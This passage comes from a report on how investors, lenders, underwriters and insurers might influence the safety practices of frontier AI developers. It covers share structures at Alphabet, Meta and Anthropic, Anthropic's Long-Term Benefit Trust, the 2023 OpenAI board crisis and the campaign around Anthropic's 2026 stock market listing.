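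One reason is probably who files the proposals. The one about outside data came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, and many others come from environmental organisations, religious investors and unions. These groups apply their existing concerns to AI. People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk have seldom used shareholder votes, and the results so far give them little reason to do so more often.

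### Whether companies changed course anyway

A proposal can influence a company without winning a majority. The company may give the filer part of what they want in return for withdrawing the proposal, or respond after the vote if a large minority supported it. In 2021, for example, shareholders withdrew a proposal at Microsoft when the company agreed to commission a human rights assessment.

Settlements like this seem uncommon on AI. Zepralka and colleagues found that an average of 90% of AI proposals since 2024 went to a vote, compared with about 70% of all proposals in 2026. Of the 50 AI proposals they counted over three years, only about five were withdrawn or excluded. The count may miss agreements reached before a proposal was published. Still, filers usually withdraw when a company offers them enough, and they have rarely withdrawn AI proposals.

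Defeated proposals have no better record. Glass Lewis reports no case in which Alphabet, Amazon or Meta changed its AI practices after a vote. Shareholders filed the same requests about data centres and outside data again a year later, which suggests that the companies had not met them. A company might have improved its disclosure without mentioning the vote, which outsiders would find hard to detect. A change in how one of these companies trains or releases a model would be easier to notice, but nothing on the public record connects such a change to a shareholder proposal.

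The best evidence that shareholder proposals can change companies comes from outside AI. McRitchie points to proxy access, a right for long-term shareholders to put their own director candidates on the company's ballot, which spread from 6 companies to about 800. New York City's comptroller began the main campaign in 2014 by filing 75 proposals at once. Many won majorities, and other companies then adopted the change without waiting for a vote. The campaign is a good model in one respect, since a few investors sent a standard request to many companies at the same time. But it took years and won levels of shareholder support that no AI proposal has approached.

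Companies have responded to investors faster on executive pay. McCarthy and colleagues report that companies that did badly in advisory votes on pay responded with extensive engagement, and nearly all had more than 80% support the next season. These boards know that another vote is coming and that shareholders may vote against the directors who set the pay. On AI, a board can expect to win easily, and in some cases the rule lets it exclude a repeat proposal.

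### The proposals for 2027

By the end of November 2026, SOC Investment Group had filed its four proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They ask each company to report its revenue from AI products and services and the revenue it would need for a competitive return on what it has invested. None of the four has published either figure, although together they have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres.

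These reports could help an investor who cares about safety, though they are not about safety. A revenue target would give investors who want a model delayed a first idea of what the delay would cost, and would show how much commercial pressure the managers face. But shareholders who learn the returns are poor might press for faster releases. Because the proposal asks for financial information, it should appeal to asset managers that avoid social questions, so it may well do better than the 7.6% average.

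Other investors have little time left to add a proposal about severe risk. Based on the date of Alphabet's last proxy statement, the deadline for its 2027 meeting is about 25 December 2026. A suitable proposal could ask about procedures, such as who at Google can halt a training run. Alphabet might object that the subject is ordinary business, or that the proposal is substantially the same as the audit committee proposal that failed with 3.7% of the vote. SEC staff are no longer involved, so the filer would have to go to court to contest either claim.

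Filing in a hurry can also block later proposals. If a first proposal on the subject gets less than 5% of the vote, which at Alphabet means less than about 11% of the votes outside the founders' control, the company can exclude further proposals on it for three years. An investor who doubts that enough of the large asset managers would vote for it by June 2027 would do better to spend the year persuading them, provided the rule still exists in 2028.

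## Who holds the votes at frontier AI companies

An investor who spent a year persuading every large asset manager could win a vote at Amazon, where each share has one vote, but would lose at Alphabet. If every holder of Alphabet's ordinary voting shares who voted in June 2026 had backed a proposal, it would still have received only about 32% of the votes. At most other frontier developers, outside investors have no better chance than at Alphabet, and at some they have less.

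### Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet has three classes of shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, reports 5.8 billion Class A shares with one vote each, 836 million Class B shares with ten, and 5.5 billion Class C shares with none. Insiders own nearly all the Class B shares, which make up 6.9% of the total and carry 58.9% of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, controlled 52.7% of the votes in April 2026 and, according to Glass Lewis, 52.9% by the June meeting. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder, had 2.5%.

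The voting majority held by Alphabet's founders has no end date. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which carry no votes, so new stock dilutes the founders' ownership but not their voting power. They would fall just below half of the votes if they converted about 70 million Class B shares, roughly a tenth of their holding, into Class A and sold them.

At the June meeting, Alphabet shareholders voted 8.50 billion to 3.85 billion against a proposal to give every share one vote within seven years. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so estimating how outside shareholders voted requires assuming that the founders and the other Class B holders all voted against it.

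| Way of counting | Support |
|---|---|
| All votes, including abstentions | 31.1% |
| Without the founders' votes | About 79% |
| Without any Class B votes | About 96% |
| Votes in favour as a share of all Class A shares, voted or not | About 66% |

Glass Lewis reports 31.2% for the same vote. The last line is the most cautious because it counts every Class A shareholder who did not vote as opposed, and it still shows two-thirds in favour.

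At Meta the equivalent proposal received 26.5% of the vote. Glass Lewis puts founder control at 60.8% of the votes, which leaves 39.2% for other shareholders. If every share had been voted, about 68% of the other shareholders' votes would have supported the proposal. The real figure must be higher, because some of those shareholders did not vote, which raised the founder's share of the votes cast above 60.8%.

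Alphabet's executive pay plan passed with 81% of the vote, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that only 41% of the votes outside Class B supported it. Alphabet holds that vote every three years, so those shareholders' next chance to vote on pay is in 2029.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's structure is more complex. The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last draft of the prospectus before the listing, describes five classes of stock.

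| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
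| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share decides almost everything put to a general vote, including shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Selling more Class A stock does not dilute it. The co-founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each has pledged to give away 80%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company shortly before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

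The founders hold more than 50.1% of the votes because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that the 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into a charitable fund are about 5% of the company. On that basis, the seven founders own about a tenth of the company and control at least 55% of the votes when they agree. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

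Outside investors could still win a general vote if the founders disagreed among themselves. When a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes. Seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority unless someone abstains, but if one left, the remaining six could split evenly and the Class A holders would decide the vote.

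The founders' share lapses once at least five of the seven have been gone from their company for 90 days. Even then, outside investors would gain little. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would split into three groups with three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies once used this arrangement to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped it. The trust would still pick most of the directors, because its share has no expiry date.

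Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic do not give them votes either. Their Class N shares normally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer can vote but Amazon and Google cannot. Rijo adds that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. An investor who persuaded Amazon's board to take AI risk seriously would therefore gain no votes at Anthropic.

### The trust that picks most of the directors

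The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has seats for five trustees, and four were filled in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They hold no Anthropic equity, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when it announced Bernanke's appointment. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

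The trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board, but it did not have a majority when loops described the board in early October. One of its four seats had been vacant since May, which left the trust with three directors and the other shareholders with three. The charter then in force let Amodei, the chief executive, break a tie. For about five months, the body that was supposed to check him had left him with the deciding vote.

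The trust's influence is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. These accounts can both be true, because the trust can dismiss the directors who oversee management, and the company's scaling policy requires its approval for certain risk assessments. But trustees cannot simply cancel a training run they object to.

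Critics disagree about whether the trust is too strong or too weak. Jesse Fried, a corporate law professor at Harvard, objects to guardians who are hard to remove. His example in Fortune (2026) is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. In 2021 the brand said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven US states pulled almost $1 billion of pension holdings out of Unilever. Fried called the arrangement "ill-considered" and had assumed nobody would copy it.

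An older, opposite complaint is that Anthropic's trust has too little power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the listing, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could act against their wishes. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later found that the company's charter set voting thresholds for such changes, but Anthropic has since amended the charter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

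If Mowshowitz is right, Fried's objection is much weaker, because somebody can restrain the trustees. But those who can are the managers the trust is meant to supervise and their staff. Many employees own stock, and they might have to choose between the trust and management just when the trust is slowing the company down. Some joined because of the company's safety mission and might side with the trustees, but I would not rely on that.

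The non-profit board that controlled OpenAI's business had the legal power to fire the chief executive, but it could not run the company without the staff. In November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision. Fortune notes that the safety-focused directors then lost their seats.

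Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this view. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety. Stubbs may come closest, since he advises the government on national security as a member of the scientific group JASON.

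Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, discusses with Roberto Tallarita, of Harvard Law School, what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Much probably depends on whether the trustees would actually dismiss a director, which cannot be known in advance from any document.

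The trustees are still the most promising people for an investor to approach at Anthropic. They can change most of the board without waiting for a shareholder vote, and they have no shares to protect. Investors could ask them to keep every seat filled, to appoint a trustee who has worked on AI safety, and to publish the trust's governing agreement, which was not public when loops wrote. Investors could also approach the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both chosen by the trust.

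### OpenAI, SpaceX and Alibaba

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose against its owners' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the sole right to appoint and remove the directors. Microsoft held about 27% but had no such right. The Foundation's safety committee could also halt the release of a model.

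Those are considerable powers, but nearly everyone on the Foundation's board then also sat on the company's board, so the people who could dismiss the company's directors were mostly those same directors. OpenAI's planned listing may change these terms, so an investor who wants more separation between the two boards should ask for it before the listing.

SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI. In 2025, before SpaceX listed, its founder, Elon Musk, held about 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes. If he has kept a similar majority, outside shareholders cannot outvote him. They may not even be able to put a proposal to a vote if SpaceX uses the limits that Texas law allows.

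Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, gives each ordinary share one vote but limits what the votes can achieve. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of mainly senior managers, may nominate a simple majority of the board. If shareholders reject one of its nominees, it can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Changing this rule takes 95% of the votes at a meeting. Directors serve staggered three-year terms, much like those Anthropic plans for the period after its founders.

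### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon each have one class of voting stock, and their shareholders elect every director each year. No shareholder comes close to a majority. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together hold about a fifth of each company, so a campaign that won them over would have a real chance of succeeding. Shareholders who together hold enough stock can also call a special meeting instead of waiting for the annual one.

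These two companies matter to frontier AI mainly because they finance and supply other developers, though both also build their own models. Shareholders could replace the whole board of Anthropic's or OpenAI's largest backers within about a year and still have no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI. They could, however, change how much money and computing power the developers receive, and on what terms, which may matter more than a vote.

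### What founder control blocks and what it protects

Founders with a majority of votes can ignore shareholders who want more caution as well as those who want faster releases. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story, describes Anthropic's structure as insulating its leaders from market forces, and Anthropic presents this as a way of protecting its mission.

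So far, no majority of outside shareholders has voted to make an AI company more careful, so founders' extra votes have not changed the outcome. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that, without the Class B votes, the most popular AI proposal would have received 38% and the one on board oversight of AI 12%. AI proposals have also lost heavily at Amazon, where no founder can decide the result.

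After an AI accident, investors who had ignored safety might turn against a board within weeks, as mining investors did after the Brumadinho dam collapsed. They could then threaten directors' seats at Microsoft or Amazon, but at Alphabet or Meta they could only embarrass the directors unless the founders sided with them.

Whether founder control protects safety depends on what the founders want and where the pressure to hurry comes from. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If so, the pressure comes from competitors, and a voting majority does not protect against it. A voting majority also cannot stop investors from selling their shares, which would hurt employees paid in stock and make it harder to raise money.

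Still, a founder who decided to delay a model at great expense would need that majority, because investors at a company with ordinary shares could replace the board before the delay ended. This protection helps only if a founder uses it, and outsiders cannot make a founder do so.

Investors seem unlikely to refuse such terms. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, since the founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes, but the record gives fund managers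 little financial reason to avoid these companies.

### Who can remove the board

| Company | Who can replace most of the directors | How soon | What outside shareholders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Whenever the trustees agree | Nothing by vote while the founders agree; after their share lapses, contest a minority of seats over about three years |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, under the 2025 terms | At any time | Nothing by vote |
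| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | By the next annual meeting, around June 2027 | Record their opposition |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | By the next annual meeting, around June 2027 | Record their opposition |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, if he kept his majority after the listing | By the next annual meeting | Record their opposition |
| Microsoft | A majority of shareholders | Within a year, or sooner at a special meeting | Replace the whole board |
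| Amazon | A majority of shareholders | Within a year, or sooner at a special meeting | Replace the whole board |
| Alibaba | No group at a single annual meeting | About three years for every seat to come up | Reject nominees, though the Partnership can appoint substitutes |

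## Conditions attached to money: funding rounds, loans and stock market listings

Outside shareholders cannot vote out the board of Anthropic or OpenAI, but both companies have had to keep asking outsiders for money. In an ordinary engagement, the company can delay, because nothing changes until it agrees to what the investor wants. In a funding round, the investor can set terms before agreeing to provide the money, and the company usually needs an answer by a certain date.

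That date can be close. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to now財經's *【Anthropic】紐約市審計長去信CEO 促叫停IPO直至解決安全疑慮* (2026). Four quarters at that level would bring in about $67 billion, less than the commitments falling due, even before salaries.

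An investor loses this leverage if somebody else will invest on easier terms. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the company set conditions for its investors, asking them not to back five rivals, according to Reuters. A fund that demands a safety condition in a round like that will probably lose its place to one that doesn't. An investor has a better chance of getting such a condition accepted when money is scarce, or when it also supplies something hard to replace, such as computing power.

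The table lists the main instruments and the nearest thing to a safety condition that has become public for each.

| Instrument | Who holds it | Time it takes | Safety condition on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Lead investors in a private round | Weeks to negotiate | None set by an investor |
| Consent rights | Large private investors, partners | At once, when the company needs consent | Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board |
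| Information rights | Large private investors | Usually quarterly | None |
| Funding in stages | Investors and suppliers | At each payment | None |
| Loan covenants | Banks, bondholders, suppliers who lend | Quarterly checks, then weeks to put a breach right | None standard |
| Underwriters' checks | Banks that sell new shares | Months, up to the day the sale closes | Disclosure of risks only |
| Liability insurance | Insurers | Yearly renewal | Tests for some AI products |

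### Seats, vetoes and information

A lead investor in a private round often asks for a board seat. The director it appoints can raise questions about every later model, but has only one vote and owes duties to the company as well as to the fund. These seats usually end when the company goes public.

Consent rights can let investors veto certain decisions, such as selling the company, issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs or changing its charter. The standard list doesn't include training or releasing models. An investor could add a clause requiring investor consent before the company weakens its safety framework, which would restrict the company only if it wanted to do so.

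Microsoft and OpenAI had something close to this in their joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review important models before either company put them into use. In late 2022 Microsoft, the investor, tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. It admitted to the New York Times in 2024 that it had run the tests without the board reviewing them first.

The best-known safety condition in the purchase of an AI laboratory is the ethics board that DeepMind's founders required when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Google never published the names of the board's members, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had turned down the founders' long-running request for more independence. The founders had little left to bargain with once Google owned the company, and an investor who pays the full amount upfront has the same problem.

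Information rights give large private investors regular accounts, but a pension fund that invests through a venture fund gets only what the fund's manager passes on. Angelo Calvello, a trustee of a police pension fund, argues in Institutional Investor that almost nobody asks these managers whether they looked at safety before investing. He suggests asking who has the authority to halt a deployment, and whether that person has ever used it. A pension fund could send these questions immediately. A manager who expects them has a reason to put them to the developer before the next funding round, though the answers would give the pension fund no power over the developer.

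### Money paid in stages

In a staged deal, an investor promises a total and pays it in parts as the company meets agreed conditions. Each payment gives the investor another chance to enforce its terms, so staged deals suit a fast-moving technology better than a single purchase does. They are also common in AI. Anthropic's last private round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had committed earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*.

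The known conditions mostly reward growth. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia systems. An investor could similarly tie a payment to an outside evaluator's report on the next model, but no frontier developer has disclosed such a term.

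Suppliers also have power through their ordinary contracts. SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, was supplying Anthropic with 325,000 Nvidia chips for $1.25 billion a month, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*. Anthropic would notice an interruption within hours. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

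### Lenders, underwriters and insurers

A covenant is a promise in a loan contract, such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. If the borrower breaks it and doesn't fix the breach, the lender can demand early repayment. Calvello notes that no standard covenant covers an AI system that does something its developers did not intend.

Lenders already attach conditions to address other dangers. Under the Equator Principles, which date from 2003, more than a hundred banks require environmental and social safeguards in the large projects they finance. The interest rate on some company loans also depends on environmental targets, but it usually changes by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a credit line of $4 billion, the size OpenAI arranged in October 2024, an increase of 0.05 points would cost $2 million a year if the company borrowed the full amount. A lender's right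 to demand early repayment would worry a developer far more, but lenders would hesitate to use it because the developer might be unable to repay everything at once.

US law makes underwriters, the banks that sell new shares in a listing, liable for material errors in the prospectus unless they can show that they investigated properly. They question managers, read contracts and obtain a letter from the accountants, and they can still pull out on the last day if something serious happens. But their legal duty is to make sure that the company describes its dangers accurately, not that it reduces them, so a prospectus that truthfully warns of losing control of a model can pass.

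Banks could ask for a letter from a safety evaluator as well as one from the accountants. METR had employee-level access to Anthropic five weeks before trading began, so it could probably have written such a letter. No bank has said publicly that it asked for one.

Insurers can demand inspections before they cover a risk, as they did with steam boilers in the nineteenth century, and can change their terms at each yearly renewal. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, sells cover for AI agents that pass its tests, but its customers are mainly companies that build products on other developers' models. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks. An insurer with that limit loses the same amount in a $300 million accident as in a $30 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to focus on the largest disasters.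 Insurers can also decline to cover AI at all, and several large ones asked US regulators in 2025 for permission to do so.

### OpenAI, 17 to 21 November 2023

OpenAI provides the clearest evidence that money can influence a frontier developer within days, though its investors had almost no formal rights. The company advised them in its operating agreement to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

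On Friday 17 November, the non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned that evening, and three senior researchers left too.

On Saturday, venture investors including Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return and looked to Microsoft for help. Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt.

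Altman went back to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Around midnight in San Francisco, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new laboratory inside Microsoft.

On Monday, the employees published their letter threatening to leave. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everybody. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter. Reuters reported that some investors were considering suing the board.

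Late on Tuesday, four and a half days after Altman's dismissal, the two sides agreed that he would return under a new board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

The staff's threat to resign was probably decisive, but Microsoft made it much more credible. Several hundred people who resign from a laboratory cannot continue its work without computing, salaries and access to its models. Microsoft could offer the computing and salaries, and its licence covered the models it needed. It had also delivered only part of the $13 billion, much of it as computing, so it could have withheld the rest. It is unknown whether Microsoft privately threatened to do so.

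The venture investors mattered less. They had no votes on the board and a weak legal case, and nobody sued. They contributed mainly through their planned share purchase, which gave employees a personal reason to want the company back as it had been.

How far this episode set investors against safety depends on why the board dismissed Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Even on WilmerHale's account, investors helped overturn a decision by the only body legally required to put the mission ahead of profit.

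An investor who wanted caution could not easily repeat this. Microsoft and most of the staff wanted the same outcome in 2023, but employees would be much less likely to side with an investor seeking a delay that reduced the value of their shares.

### SoftBank's deadline

Investors usually write conditions into the contract, as SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, did in March 2025 when it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The investors would pay $10 billion first and the rest around the end of the year, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not completed its restructuring by 31 December. Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round could ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years.

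OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, seven months after the agreement, and SoftBank paid the remainder by the end of December. That is quick for a change that needed Microsoft's consent and the cooperation of two state attorneys general. SoftBank was only partly responsible, because OpenAI had already announced its plan to restructure in December 2024. The condition mainly put $20 billion of funding at risk if OpenAI delayed.

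OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits, which gave them more to gain from rapid growth. It also led public officials to set the most concrete safety conditions that anyone has attached to a frontier developer's money. The attorneys general of Delaware and California declined to oppose the plan only after OpenAI accepted their terms. These require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions, and they preserve the power of the non-profit's safety committee to stop a release.

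SoftBank's deadline probably helped the attorneys general, because OpenAI stood to lose half of the $40 billion if they withheld approval past December. An investor that wants safety terms may therefore get further by taking its request to an official whose approval the company needs by a certain date than by writing to the company.

### The campaign around Anthropic's listing

On 12 September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI postponed its stock market listing (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a listing "ill-advised" (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Anthropic went ahead with its listing, and campaigners used the warnings of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, against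 him.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they asked for or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | SOC Investment Group | Asked Anthropic to delay | No delay |
| Week of 12 October | Mark Levine, New York City comptroller | Asked Anthropic to pause until it had answered its own safety concerns | Talks began by 16 October |
| 21 October | SOC Investment Group | Asked Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan to postpone | Sale continued |
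| 26 October | Anthropic | Published its prospectus | Outsiders could read the share structure |
| 2 November | Levine | Repeated his warning and added shareholders' rights | Founders kept their majority |
| 10 November | SOC Investment Group | Urged possible buyers to be cautious | Strong demand |
| 18 November | Center for AI Safety | Published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" | Trading began the next day |

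Levine's case was partly financial. He warned that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could sharply lower the share price, 金融界 reported. Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) noted that Amodei, the letter's recipient, had himself called for an industry-wide slowdown. The talks, also reported in La República's *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026), evidently did not satisfy Levine. By 2 November he was calling for Anthropic to address AI risks and governance before it listed, according to البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026).

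On its AI page, SOC Investment Group also argues that buying shares at a listing or soon afterwards has historically lost money, and it urges pension funds to be careful with SpaceX and OpenAI as well. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, had more than 1,000 signatures on its statement by 24 November. It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. In *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, Combs (2026) reported critics' complaint that the company had retreated on its promises about regulation.

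None of this visibly reduced demand. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public and another $26 billion privately. The banks then used their option to buy extra shares, which took the total to nearly $120 billion. Banks seldom exercise such an option in full unless the share price is holding up. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day, 7% above the offer price.

The bad news that did affect the price was about slowing growth. On 14 October Anthropic told investors that its revenue had risen 45% in the quarter, after more than doubling in the one before. Some investors then began to discuss a valuation of about $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion, according to Reuters sources cited by now財經. Levine's letter became public at about the same time, but those reports tied the lower figure to growth. In the same weeks, market jitters sidelined every other large technology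 listing planned for the autumn, according to KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026). Investors can evidently stop a listing within days when they doubt the price.

The letters to the banks also came late. Anthropic had chosen its banks by early June, so they had been working on the sale for more than four months when SOC Investment Group wrote to their boards. The banks stood to split a $550 million fee, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO underwriting discount hits $550 million in SEC filing* (2026), and a bank that withdrew would have left its part to competitors. The campaign would have had a better chance if SOC had written in June, when the banks were drawing up their questions for the company.

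At SpaceX, a letter from investors with more money had also failed, though it was sent no further ahead of the listing. On 14 May, New York City Comptroller Levine, New York State Comptroller DiNapoli and Marcie Frost, the head of the Californian pension fund CalPERS, who together represented more than $1 trillion, objected to the company's planned governance (New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026)). SpaceX listed 29 days later and raised $75 billion. It already had the money when SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC, four days after the listing, that the prospectus had not mentioned the departure of xAI co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

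A campaign against a listing needs investors who commit to not buying shares, and neither campaign announced any. Funds that make this commitment can bargain because the company can count the orders it would lose, which it can't do with a general call for caution. Even a sizeable boycott might have failed at Anthropic, since almost a quarter of the first $107 billion came from seven technology companies. Five of them sell it chips or computing, so they gain when it expands.

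### What changes once the cash arrives

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale. That would pay all the commitments due in the year to September 2027 and leave $46 billion, without counting any revenue. An investor now has very little bargaining power if it offers Anthropic another billion dollars on condition that it delay a model.

The listing also cancelled some conditions. Google had offered Anthropic another $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and AMD had promised money as Anthropic met its milestones. Both bought shares at the listing and counted the purchases against those promises. Zinner calculates that this turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash. If any of those conditions had concerned safety, Anthropic could have escaped them in the same way. An investor who wants a condition to last should write into the contract that it survives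 a listing.

The leverage may return, because Anthropic's longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, more than its present cash can cover. It will need rapid growth or more borrowing and share sales, and if it borrows, lenders will have a chance to add covenants. But if Anthropic stays out of the market for twenty months, the time horizon of the best models would double between five and six times before then.

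OpenAI still needs outside money and has not yet listed its shares, so investors could set the next conditions on a frontier developer there. Its underwriters will start their checks months before the prospectus is public, and an investor with a safety request should raise it with them, and with the funds likely to buy shares, before then. Alphabet is the hardest developer to influence this way, because its search and advertising profits pay for much of its AI work.

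### Caution or speed

On the public record, conditions attached to money have mostly pushed frontier developers towards growth. Microsoft and the venture funds helped restore Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. SoftBank made half of its OpenAI funding round conditional on a structure with uncapped profits, and chip suppliers pay developers more as the developers install more chips. The investors who asked Anthropic and SpaceX for caution did not secure a delay.

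This record probably exaggerates the imbalance. If an investor quietly talked a company out of a risky release, neither would be likely to announce it. SoftBank's condition concerned OpenAI's legal form, so it affects the pace of development indirectly. Some investors also accept slower returns. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory that Sutskever founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year while saying that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its investors did not insist on products, but they also have no way to make it careful.

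A stock market listing adds steady pressure for profit, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some protection against it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as a contrast. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse an offer so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth, even if they doubted that Musk was the right owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to consider such doubts. But experts quoted in the article think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit, so its directors could also defend a decision to move quickly.

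The investors who want caution have the least money in the deals where conditions are set. New York City's exposure to Anthropic was under $10 million, while Google paid about $10 billion for shares in November alone. A pension fund can narrow that gap only through the managers of its venture, private equity and bond funds, who negotiate terms on much larger sums but seldom hear from clients about safety.

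## Director votes, lawsuits and selling: other ways to act quickly

Anthropic no longer needs any particular investor's money, but people who own listed shares have some rights regardless of what the company needs. They can vote against a director at the next annual meeting, demand to see board minutes, or sell their shares the same day. None of these steps requires owning the shares for a year first, as filing a shareholder proposal does.

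### Voting against directors

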